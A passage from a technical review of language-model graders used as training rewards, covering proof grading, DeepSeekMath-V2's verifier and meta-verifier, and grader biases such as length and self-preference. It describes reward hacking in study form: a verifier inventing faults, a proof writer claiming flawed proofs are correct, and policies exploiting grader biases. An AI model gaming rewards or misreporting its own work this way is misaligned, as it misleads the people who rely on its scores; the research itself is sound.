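Experts who use such schemes still differ by a point fairly often, so a one-point disagreement between a grader and an expert is weak evidence that the grader is wrong. Ma and colleagues had more than one expert mark 41% of their proofs, and the marks fell within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. In a smaller collection from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts gave the same mark to 58% of proofs and came within one point on 85%.

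Most of these studies report the *mean absolute error*, the average distance in points between the grader's mark and the expert's. Some also report *quadratic weighted kappa*, a measure of agreement that penalizes each miss by the square of its distance, so a four-point miss counts sixteen times as much as a one-point miss. The two experts in Ospanov and colleagues' study reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76.

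### Graders without a marking scheme

Mahdavi and colleagues began with the simplest setup, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro read a problem and a proof, looked for errors step by step and returned a mark. They used 385 proofs by twelve models that experts had already marked for MathArena, a site that tests models on recent contests. They marked another 90 proofs themselves, all written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a four-point scale that they converted to olympiad marks.

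The grader separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, but it marked the incomplete ones inaccurately. On the MathArena proofs, its mean absolute error was 2.32 points, whereas giving every proof the experts' average mark would have produced an error of 1.87. The grader almost never gave a mark below 3, and no cut-off reliably separated proofs that made some progress from those that made none.

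Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with another grader, OpenAI's o3. Its scores for both weak and good proofs were closer to the middle of the scale when it had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. It over-scored proofs worth 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points, and it gave proofs worth 5 to 7 an average of 0.8 points less than it did when it had both documents.

Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that this is because a grader can reject an incomplete proof after finding one hole, but to mark it fairly, the grader must also judge how much work the proof's approach still needs. It may be unable to complete that approach even if it can solve the problem another way. GRPO would cancel out the extra marks if every proof received the same number, but extra marks that increase as proofs get worse narrow the gap between a hopeless attempt and a promising one.

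Luong and colleagues tested graders on a larger scale, using a benchmark of 1,000 proofs divided almost evenly between correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. The grader sees only the problem and the proof. The most accurate model, o3, classified 54.0% of the proofs correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 44.3% correctly.

Yet when the same researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines and had it score 14 models on two sets of 30 problems, the models' average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 and 0.93. The extra material explains part of this agreement, and averaging explains much of the rest. If errors are independent, the typical error in an average is the error on one proof divided by the square root of the number of proofs, so a typical error of 2 points on one proof falls below 0.4 over thirty.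 A benchmark can rely on such averages, but reinforcement learning rewards each proof separately, so each reward carries the full grading error for that proof. Even with the extra material, the grader's most common confusion on single proofs was between "incorrect" and "partial".

### What reference solutions and marking schemes change

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of each document on the grading of 435 proofs, which three models wrote for 145 problems from six contests. Six models graded the proofs under four conditions. The table gives each grader's mean absolute error in points.

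| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference solution did. All the graders except o3 had a lower error with the scheme alone than with both documents, though the difference for GPT-5 is negligible. The scheme also removed most of the over-scoring. DeepSeek-R1 gave 2.58 points too many on average without either document and 0.42 too many with the scheme.

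Mahdavi and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. Their workflow sorts known solutions into groups, finds the group closest to the proof, breaks the matching solution into its main ideas, divides seven points among them and then grades the proof. On the MathArena proofs, adding a similar solution without a rubric barely changed the error, from 2.32 to 2.27. Adding the rubric reduced it to 1.49. The best version, with an error of 1.26, awarded points for milestones, which are intermediate statements that a proof can reach by any method. Sampling the one-step grader repeatedly and averaging its marks gave no consistent improvement, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

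Part of the benefit in Ma and colleagues' study comes from giving the grader the same marking scheme that the experts used. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. When the researchers replaced a scheme with a new one from the same model and prompt, o3's marks agreed less closely with the experts'. Developers who generate schemes automatically for training will therefore probably see a smaller gain than the table suggests.

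Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2025 and inserted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, that would lose a chosen number of points under the marking scheme. Errors in fundamental steps lost more points because later steps depend on them. Two experts marked the 48 altered proofs. No model tested reached a kappa of 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without these two documents, the best kappa was 0.53. Providing them raised kappa by only 0.06 on average, and some small models did worse with them because they failed to follow the reference solution and invented content.

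Some newer models still over-score on this test. When given both documents and the prompt from Ma and colleagues, and scored by majority vote over sixteen readings, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave 1.33 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.21 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.71 too few. An altered proof closely resembles the reference solution, which may make its errors easier to overlook than those in a model's own failed attempt. Another method had the model argue for each mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge how fair those arguments were, judging the plausible marks more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's at 0.66. All these figures come from six problems.

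Ma and colleagues studied the errors a well-equipped grader still makes by examining 50 proofs on which at least two of five gradings by o3 differed from the expert's mark by two points or more. The grader gave too much credit about as often as too little, at 10.8% and 12.2%. It gave too much to proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme or used advanced techniques, even when a central claim was false. It also treated fatal errors, such as a reduction that fails, as small omissions. It gave too little when it penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, deducted twice for one flaw or required justification for trivial steps. In several of these cases, the grader identified the flaw but misjudged how many points to deduct.

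### Closer marks and better rankings

A grader whose marks are closer to the experts' does not always rank proofs better, and GRPO depends on the ranking within a group. Ma and colleagues measured the ranking of proofs with *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when the grader puts proofs of the same problem in the experts' order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Giving o3 both the reference solution and the marking scheme reduced its error by 43% but raised its tau only from 0.44 to 0.50.

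Changing the instructions can improve one measure while worsening the other. When Ma and colleagues told graders to follow the marking scheme literally, the error fell from 1.34 to 1.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 1.37 to 1.27 for o4-mini, both of which tended to over-score. But their tau also worsened, from 0.53 to 0.48 and from 0.48 to 0.44 respectively. For o3, which had almost no bias to correct, literal marking made both measures worse. A grader that follows the scheme literally penalises valid alternative routes, which flexible instructions would let it credit.

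*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) reports the opposite problem, graders that were too harsh. Six models marked 28 students' answers to seven questions from an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. Under a strict prompt that asked for explicit evidence and complete justification, the models withheld credit for partly correct ideas. The researchers then wrote a liberal prompt that credited valid ideas despite imperfect notation or wording, which reduced every model's average error per question. The averages ranged from 2.22 to 2.52 points under the strict prompt and from 1.87 to 2.11 under the liberal one.

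With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the liberal prompt reduced the average error in students' total scores from 12.66 to 8.00 points, but it may have worsened their ranking. The correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, although that drop is uncertain with only 28 students. The researchers added the liberal prompt after seeing harsh marks in preliminary grading, so its success does not show that leniency helps in general. Olympiad graders without a marking scheme, for example, need to be stricter.

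Having a grader choose the best of several proofs from one model tests its ranking more directly. Ma and colleagues had o3 write sixteen proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked all 464. Their final grader, which takes the median of five readings by o3 with both documents, chose proofs that averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for perfect choices. A grader that returned only "correct" or "incorrect" chose proofs that averaged 2.48, because it could not rank the proofs within either class. The median grader also beat methods that compare proofs in pairs. The researchers did not train a policy on these marks.

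### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the grader, then the proof writer

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used graded proof scores as training rewards, without reference solutions. They collected 17,503 problems from a competition mathematics website and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. A proof scores 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or critical gap.

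The half mark covers proofs that essentially work, roughly those worth 5 or 6 on the olympiad scale, so it is much narrower than olympiad partial credit. A proof that completes half the argument and then stops has a critical gap, so it scores 0, although an olympiad examiner might give it 3. Scoring this way avoids the range in which graders are least reliable, but does not reward progress within it.

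DeepSeek next trained a grader, which it calls a *verifier*, to match the experts. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, summarises any faults and gives a score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the verifier's reward is

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. A one-level miss therefore earns half the reward, and a verifier that confuses a perfect proof with a worthless one earns nothing. Under this rule, 0.5 is the best answer unless the verifier thinks that one of the extremes is more likely than not.

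A verifier can receive this reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it invents the fault that supposedly justifies it. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained a *meta-verifier* on mathematicians' scores of the verifier's written analyses. The meta-verifier checks whether the claimed faults exist and whether they justify the proof's score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an analysis built on invented faults receives little or no reward. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Because the verifier was trained on a reward that used the meta-verifier's scores, the gain needs independent support.

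In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models as graders of university-level proofs. The share of invalid proofs that the models correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when their reasons also had to match the experts' analysis, so right verdicts with wrong reasons are common. The researchers then trained two versions of a verifier, one rewarded only for correct verdicts and the other for sound reasons too. In a held-out test of 94 proofs, the first rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, a difference of only a handful of proofs.

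With the verifier in place, DeepSeek trained the proof writer, using GRPO and starting from the verifier's own parameters. In the basic version, the reward is simply the verifier's score for the proof. But when the researchers asked a proof writer to check its own work in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore required each response to contain a proof followed by a self-assessment with its own score. Write $s$ for the verifier's score of the proof, $s'$ for the writer's own score and $m$ for the meta-verifier's score of the self-assessment. The reward for a correctly formatted response is

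$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

The table gives this reward when the self-assessment is otherwise faultless ($m = 1$).

| Verifier's score | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A policy that writes a failed proof earns 0.24 if it admits the failure and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The weights also ensure that a proof with a higher score from the verifier always earns more, whatever the self-assessment. A proof that the verifier scores 1 earns at least 0.76, a half-mark proof earns between 0.38 and 0.62, and a failed one earns at most 0.24.

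As the proof writer improves, its errors become subtler and the verifier misses more of them. DeepSeek therefore retrained the verifier on new proofs and gradually automated their labelling. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and an analysis that reports faults counts only if most of several meta-verification checks confirm them. The proof receives the lowest score any analysis gave it, provided enough confirmed analyses support that score. If no check confirms a fault, the proof is labelled 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels matched expert judgments well, but give no figure.

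Experts marked the system's final contest proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. These results also depended on a large search at test time, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof and up to sixteen rounds of revision. They show that a grader of this kind can support expert-level work, but not how much the half mark or the second check contributed to training.

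### Accepting a proof only when every check passes

Kong and colleagues use a stricter rule in AdvancedMathBench. Their trained verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it marks it correct all eight times, so no proof gets part marks. They use the verifier to score models on 245 university-level problems, not to train them.

The unanimity rule addresses graders' common tendency to accept too many proofs. On the researchers' set of 888 proofs with expert labels, gpt-oss-120b accepted 95% of the valid proofs but also 61% of the invalid ones. A subtle error may show up in only one or two readings, so even a single objection is informative. On the 94 held-out proofs, with unanimity required, the trained verifier rejected 85.0% of the invalid proofs, up from 77.0%, and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones, down slightly from 81.4%.

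Both changes are much smaller than eight independent readings would produce. If each reading had accepted any valid proof with a probability of 81.4%, all eight would have accepted only 19% of valid proofs ($0.814^8 \approx 0.19$), and almost no invalid proof would have passed. In practice, the verifier usually gives the same verdict each time it reads a given proof, whether or not that verdict is right. Requiring all eight readings to accept a proof therefore rejects few additional valid proofs, but it can't remove errors that the verifier makes every time.

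Requiring unanimity rejects more valid proofs when the grader objects to trivial flaws. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs in the larger set, 94 of them because it treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as serious errors. If all eight readings must accept a proof, one such objection is enough to fail it. DeepSeek's labelling procedure also takes the lowest score, but only after the meta-verifier confirms the objection. Kong and colleagues instead addressed excessive strictness during training by adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as positive examples, which raised acceptance of valid proofs from 56.8% to 81.4%.

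If a proof earned reward only when every reading by the verifier accepted it, rewards within a group would vary less, because proofs with one repairable slip would fail along with worthless ones. Rewarding the share of readings that accept a proof would separate some of these proofs, but that share measures how often the verifier overlooks a flaw, not how much of the theorem the proof establishes.

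### From proofs to medicine, reports and fiction

Graders can use marking schemes for any task where someone can write down what a good answer contains. The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues generated from medical reference answers are one example, and the olympiad results suggest that such schemes help a grader more than the reference answer alone. But Ospanov and colleagues point out that olympiads routinely produce marking schemes and reference solutions, while most other work, such as peer review of new theorems, has neither. Writing a good scheme without a reference solution remains an open problem.

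The second check on claimed faults depends on whether anyone can confirm them. If a grader objects that an answer about warfarin omits the risk of bleeding, or that a research report's source does not support its claim, another reader can check. But if the objection is that a story's dialogue is flat, a second reader can only add another opinion.

Pessimistic scoring suits proofs because one false essential step can invalidate everything after it. Some medical criteria work the same way, since a dangerous dose makes an answer unacceptable however good the rest is. But a long report can still be good despite a weak paragraph, and failing reports for any confirmed fault would leave few to reward.

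Disagreement between experts also weakens the grader's training. DeepSeek rewards the verifier for matching an expert's mark. If half of all qualified readers would score a story 1 and the other half 0, the verifier earns 0.5 on average whether it answers 0, 0.5 or 1, so the reward doesn't favour any of these answers.

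## Biases and inconsistencies of graders

A grader is biased if it errs in the same direction whenever a certain feature, such as extra length, is present. It is inconsistent if it gives different answers to the same case. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described several biases of language-model graders in the study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models. Researchers have since measured similar biases on research reports, essays, stories and safety judgements. Some of these biases cancel out when GRPO compares the responses in a group, while others push the policy the same way at every step.

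### Systematic and random error

Write $s_{ik}$ for the score a grader gives response $i$ on its $k$-th reading, and $q_i$ for the score the response deserves. A simple model of the grader is

$$s_{ik} = q_i + a + \beta f_i + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here $a$ is a constant leniency, $f_i$ is a feature that should not count, such as length, and $\beta$ is the credit the grader gives for each unit of it. The random error $\varepsilon_{ik}$ averages zero over many readings. To measure a bias, researchers change only the feature, or compare the grader with experts, and average the signed differences in score. To measure inconsistency, they have the grader score the same case repeatedly and calculate the spread of the scores. The share of correct verdicts and the average absolute error each combine bias and inconsistency.

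GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which leaves

$$s_i - \bar{s} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + \beta\,(f_i - \bar{f}) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar{\varepsilon})$$

The constant $a$ cancels, but the bias $\beta$ remains whenever the responses differ in the feature, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify it. Suppose eight answers deserve the same score, but the grader gives 0.62 to the four longer ones and 0.60 to the four shorter ones. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as in a group where half the answers pass and half fail. Random error can also produce advantages of that size, but it favours different responses each time, whereas the bias favours longer ones at every step.

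### Answer order, length and tone

*Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 331 sets of two to four research reports. Its reference rankings come from rubric scores, which PhD holders and PhD students then checked. Shuffling the reports changed every tested grader's accuracy, by up to 7 percentage points, but this doesn't show which position graders favour. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) had graders choose between two short stories, showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If coming first adds the same amount to either story's score, averaging cancels the advantage.

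Position bias can affect a GRPO run when rewards come from comparing responses with one another, but not when the grader reads one response at a time. In comparisons, the policy doesn't control where its responses appear in the prompt, so randomizing their order turns the bias into random error. Even when the grader reads one response at a time, the order of the criteria can matter if it scores a whole rubric in one call.

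*Length bias* is a preference for longer text when the extra words add nothing. In fiction, it is hard to separate from a legitimate preference. Fein and colleagues took their story pairs from a Reddit forum, where the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of pairs. They discarded pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. A reward model they trained without this step strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, and its accuracy levelled off at 70% on the balanced test set. Some of the longer stories may have been better, but the model had learned to rely on length itself.

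Graders can also fail to detect excess length even when a criterion covers it. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash classified chatbot answers by length and recognised 70% of the overly brief ones but only 14% of the overly wordy ones. A rubric item against padding would have little effect with such a grader.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of automated stress tests for graders, including tests on student essays that a model had lengthened or shortened while keeping their content. On a scale from 1 to 6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the expected score by an average of 1.3 points for both versions, and Llama 4 Maverick by 0.4 for both. These are absolute errors, so they do not show whether the longer versions scored higher. Any length bias matters in training because a policy can easily change the length of its answers. A longer answer also has more chances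 to meet a rubric's criteria, so length can earn reward for good and bad reasons at once.

Graders may also reward an impressive style. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 comparisons that at least two of three graders got wrong. In four, graders overlooked missing or invented references, and the researchers note that precise-looking numbers often misled the graders. In another four, graders mistook length, layout or organisation for depth. The benchmark contains only reports of similar length, which left little room for pure length bias. The graders had no rubric, like readers who judge a report by its general impression. Graders make a similar error when they favour polished but unsound proofs.

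The evidence on confident tone is weaker. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers about finance, hiring and other regulated matters in ten ways, including a more assertive version and a more hesitant one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments of whether the answers were safe matched in only 78% of comparisons between versions. That figure combines all ten rewrites, so it does not show whether confidence helped. If it did, the effect would survive in GRPO, because a policy can write the same advice in a more confident voice.

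### Preference for the grader's own or related text

A grader may give higher scores to text that it or a related model wrote. In a less visible form of this bias, called *preference leakage*, the grader favours a model trained on data that the grader or a related model wrote.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tested whether graders favor models from their own family or models trained on their family's text. They trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students, using scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 5, and five graders scored the results. To test for family preference, they compared the gap between the two models' scores under each grader with the gap under a control grader. They reported bias only if the difference went in the predicted direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.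 To test for the effect of training data, they checked whether the gap between grader families changed with the amount of Claude's text used. No grader met either criterion. However, the test had only two trained models and no expert scores, and failing to detect a preference does not show that none exists.

Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, report a broader preference for text by any language model. OpenAI's o4-mini compared human feedback on graduate admissions test essays with feedback from Google's Gemma 3. It always judged the feedback from the version of Gemma that best matched human essay scores to be more specific and more helpful to the student than the human feedback. Three of the researchers checked 12 pairs on five criteria. The average kappa was 0.58 between two of them, but only 0.14 between o4-mini and the third's final labels.

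The low kappa exaggerates the disagreement, because on two of the five criteria it is exactly 0, as it is for any grader that always makes the same choice. The model's feedback was also longer, averaging 238 words against 198, so length may explain part of the preference.

If a grader favors the policy's model family, every response in a GRPO group gets the same bonus, so the bonus cancels within the group. It would still distort a comparison between two models. But DeShong and colleagues cite work that links self-preference to how familiar the text is to the grader, as well as to who wrote it. Familiarity can vary within a group, so if the grader rewards it, the policy can increase its reward by moving toward the grader's phrasing.

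### Leniency, severity and bunched scores

A lenient grader gives higher scores than the reference on average, and a severe one gives lower scores. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 synthetic chatbot conversations an average of 0.17 higher than the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked the conversations in a similar order to the reference, with a rank correlation of 0.81. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so these figures measure agreement with another model more than with people.

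GRPO would remove a grader's generosity if it were constant across responses. The same researchers' data on research reports suggest that it often varies. Two graders used the same yes-or-no rubrics to score reports by three commercial agents on 65 questions.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
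| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

Claude and Gemini 3 Flash ranked the agents in the same order, but Gemini's scores exceeded Claude's by three to four times as much for the two stronger agents as for the weakest. The gap between the top two was 0.072 under Claude and 0.039 under Gemini, and it was statistically significant only under Claude. A grader that passes borderline work gives more extra credit to responses that contain more of it, so the extra credit does not cancel within a training group.

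How lenient or severe a grader is also depends on the task. Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents' actions so that some broke a safety rule and others complied. Claude Opus 4.5 missed the violation in 5 of 16 records, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 compliant ones. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the severe grader was a smaller Claude model, Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the advice answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice.

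Some graders use only part of the scale. Jordan and colleagues found that their grader's essay scores stayed near the middle of a 0 to 6 scale, while people used the full range. Liu and colleagues found that graders gave most research reports 80 or 85 out of 100. But in *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings bunched toward the ends of the scale.

Bunching alone need not harm a GRPO run. If a grader halves every distance between scores, the standard deviation also halves and the advantages stay the same. Bunching does harm when it produces ties, or when it shrinks the real differences but not the random error, which then makes up more of each advantage.

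### Repeated calls, rewording and layout

The simplest test of a grader's consistency is to have it grade the same text twice. Dev and colleagues ran this test, and also tested graders on paraphrases and on text whose layout they had changed in one of three ways: adding or removing blank lines, inserting extra spaces, or indenting lines. The table shows how often the scores matched the expected ones, averaged over four graders. FORTRESS and HarmBench test whether models resist harmful requests, and their graders mostly give yes-or-no verdicts.

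| Change to the text | Student essays, scored 1 to 6 | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated reading) | 38% | 83% | 68% |
| Layout, three versions | 35–53% | 73–83% | 50–62% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 58% | 72% |

The researchers conclude that layout changes do more damage than wording changes. The HarmBench results fit that conclusion, but the FORTRESS results suggest the opposite. On the essays, graders matched the expected score less often for unchanged text than for paraphrases, so layout alone cannot explain the low rates after layout changes. The matching rates reflect consistent errors as well as instability. Most tests used only about ten texts, so a single text could change a grader's result by ten points.

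Repeatability is also weak evidence of a grader's quality when the grader rarely changes its verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the answers in their study into five languages and graded every version. GPT-4o-mini gave the same safety verdict to every advice answer in all six languages. These verdicts were perfectly consistent, but a safety criterion graded this way would add nothing to a group-relative update, because every answer in a group would get the same score.

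In the rewriting test, graders gave the same verdict on whether an answer explained its decision in only 64 to 78% of comparisons. Some of the changes in verdict may have been correct, because the rewrites may have differed in content. The ten rewrites included a compressed version, which might lose its explanation, and a hesitant version, which might gain something like a warning.

In GRPO, random changes in a grader's verdict add noise to the advantages. If the grader regularly scores one layout higher than another, that is a bias, and the policy can learn to use the higher-scoring layout. Researchers can't distinguish noise from bias by how often verdicts match; they would need the average signed change in score across many texts.

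### Which criteria graders disagree on

Different graders tend to disagree more about how good a text is than about what it contains. In the research-report comparison in *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the criteria (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on 14 to 15% of those about listing items or depth.

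Safety judgements show a similar pattern. Six graders in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. The researchers report *Krippendorff's alpha*, which resembles kappa but works for any number of graders:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement, and $D_e$ is the rate expected by chance with the same overall share of yes and no. The table gives alpha for the English responses, with raw agreement in brackets.

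| Question | Advice in regulated fields | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

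The safety row for advice has fairly high raw agreement but an alpha below zero. One severe grader is enough to cause this. In a simplified case, five graders pass every answer and a sixth fails three in four. The five always agree with one another, so raw agreement is 75%. But only one verdict in eight is a fail, so graders would disagree about 22% of the time by chance. They actually disagree 25% of the time, which makes alpha about −0.14.

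If graders disagree this much about a criterion, what the policy learns from it depends partly on the choice of grader, because graders that define "safe" differently will rank the same responses differently.

### When scores and pairwise choices conflict

A single grader can also be inconsistent, scoring answer A above answer B but choosing B when it compares them directly. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores and choices agreed on a benchmark of about 1,000 cases. For eight existing models, including one trained as a grader, they agreed in only 46 to 61% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, reached 53%. The researchers then trained a grader with GRPO, using a reward for agreement between scores and choices. It reached 65.5%, compared with 60.6% for its starting model. Some of the disagreement may come from ties, because graders in this study could also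 call two answers equal.

Consistency alone does not show which grading format is more accurate. In tests by Liu and colleagues, graders that compared two reports side by side were more accurate than graders that scored each separately, by an average of 24.8 percentage points. When scoring separately, Qwen3-235B-Instruct picked the better report 52.5% of the time, barely above chance, partly because its scores were bunched together and often tied, and the researchers counted ties as errors.

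Most GRPO runs score each output separately, the format that did worse in this test. But the test's graders gave one overall score without a rubric. A weighted sum over many criteria can take many more values, and the researchers think separate scoring needs detailed, checkable rubrics to work.

### What averaging and panels can correct

Developers often try to make a grader more reliable by averaging several readings or by using a panel of different graders. To see what this can achieve, split each grader's bias on a given response into a part $B$ that all graders share and a part of its own, which varies between graders with standard deviation $\tau$. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the random error in one reading. If $M$ graders each read the response $K$ times and all these errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average is

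$$B^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{MK}$$

More readings shrink only the last term, while more graders shrink the last two. Nothing shrinks the first. The table shows the typical error (the square root of this sum) for $B = \tau = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.10$.

| Arrangement | Calls | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, one reading | 1 | 0.122 |
| One grader, nine readings | 9 | 0.078 |
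| Three graders, three readings each | 9 | 0.067 |
| Nine graders, one reading each | 9 | 0.062 |
| No limit on graders or readings | – | 0.050 |

Using different graders for nine calls is better than calling one grader nine times, provided the graders are equally good. But if the graders share a bias, such as a preference for length, averaging their scores will not remove it, and the policy will learn to exploit it as surely as it would with one grader.

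Taking a majority vote over repeated readings makes a grader more consistent in the answer it already gives most often, so on yes-or-no criteria it can make errors more frequent. Suppose a grader misses a bleeding warning on 30% of readings. A majority vote of five readings misses it 16% of the time. But if the wording of the warning misleads the grader on 70% of readings, the majority vote misses it 84% of the time.

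The measured gains are small. On the chatbot conversations in *Autorubric*, combining three or five readings raised the share of exact matches with the labels by at most 1.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4-nano. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 to 5.4 points, but its agreement with the labels stayed close to chance. A majority vote of all three models matched 57.1% of the labels, compared with 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash alone, because two weaker graders could outvote the best one. The panel's overall scores were slightly closer to the reference, with a typical error of 0.200 compared with 0.213. The researchers ran each arrangement only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

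Dev and colleagues tested panels of graders on the edited records of agents' actions. The best panel of three classified 90.6% of them correctly, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone. But DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small graders from different model families matched human ratings better than one large grader did.

Graders from different developers can share a bias. In one case from Liu and colleagues, the question was whether reinforcement learning or distillation (training on a larger model's outputs) improves small models more. One report explained why distillation works better, which was the rubric's most heavily weighted item, and scored 0.556. The other presented evidence for reinforcement learning and scored 0.333. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all chose the lower-scoring report.

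The rubric scores came from another model, o3-mini, and may be wrong. But in 63.5% of the 52 failures, graders made the same kind of error, judging reports on qualities that the rubric did not cover. A majority vote would not have corrected any of these cases, because at least two of the three graders were wrong in each. The graders had not seen the rubric, and showing it to them would address this error more directly than adding a fourth grader.

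The way a panel combines its verdicts affects what the policy learns. In the earlier example, five graders pass every answer and the sixth fails three in four. Under a majority vote, every answer passes and the criterion has no effect on training. Under an average, answers score either 1 or 5/6. If this criterion is the whole reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation produces the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0 would, so the sixth grader alone determines which answers the policy learns from.

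## Combining verdicts into a hierarchical reward

Correct verdicts can still produce a bad reward. In the warfarin example, the weighted sum gave answer C a higher score than answer B (0.67 against 0.40), even though B mentions bleeding and C does not. C lost 5 points for the missing warning but earned 9 points on other criteria that B did not. This is an example of *compensation*, in which a weighted sum lets success on some criteria make up for failure on others, however serious the failure.

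Raising the warning's weight above 9 points would put B ahead of C. The weight must exceed the sum of all the others, which is 10 here, to guarantee that no answer without the warning can beat one with it. Ordinary rubrics give essential items far less weight than that. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, four optional items outweigh an essential one. Hierarchical rewards instead build the priority of essential items into the rule that combines the verdicts.

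### Why training finds the easy criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that compensation harms a trained policy. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts, using GRPO and a weighted-sum reward, then scored the policies in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate, physician-written criteria that played no part in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

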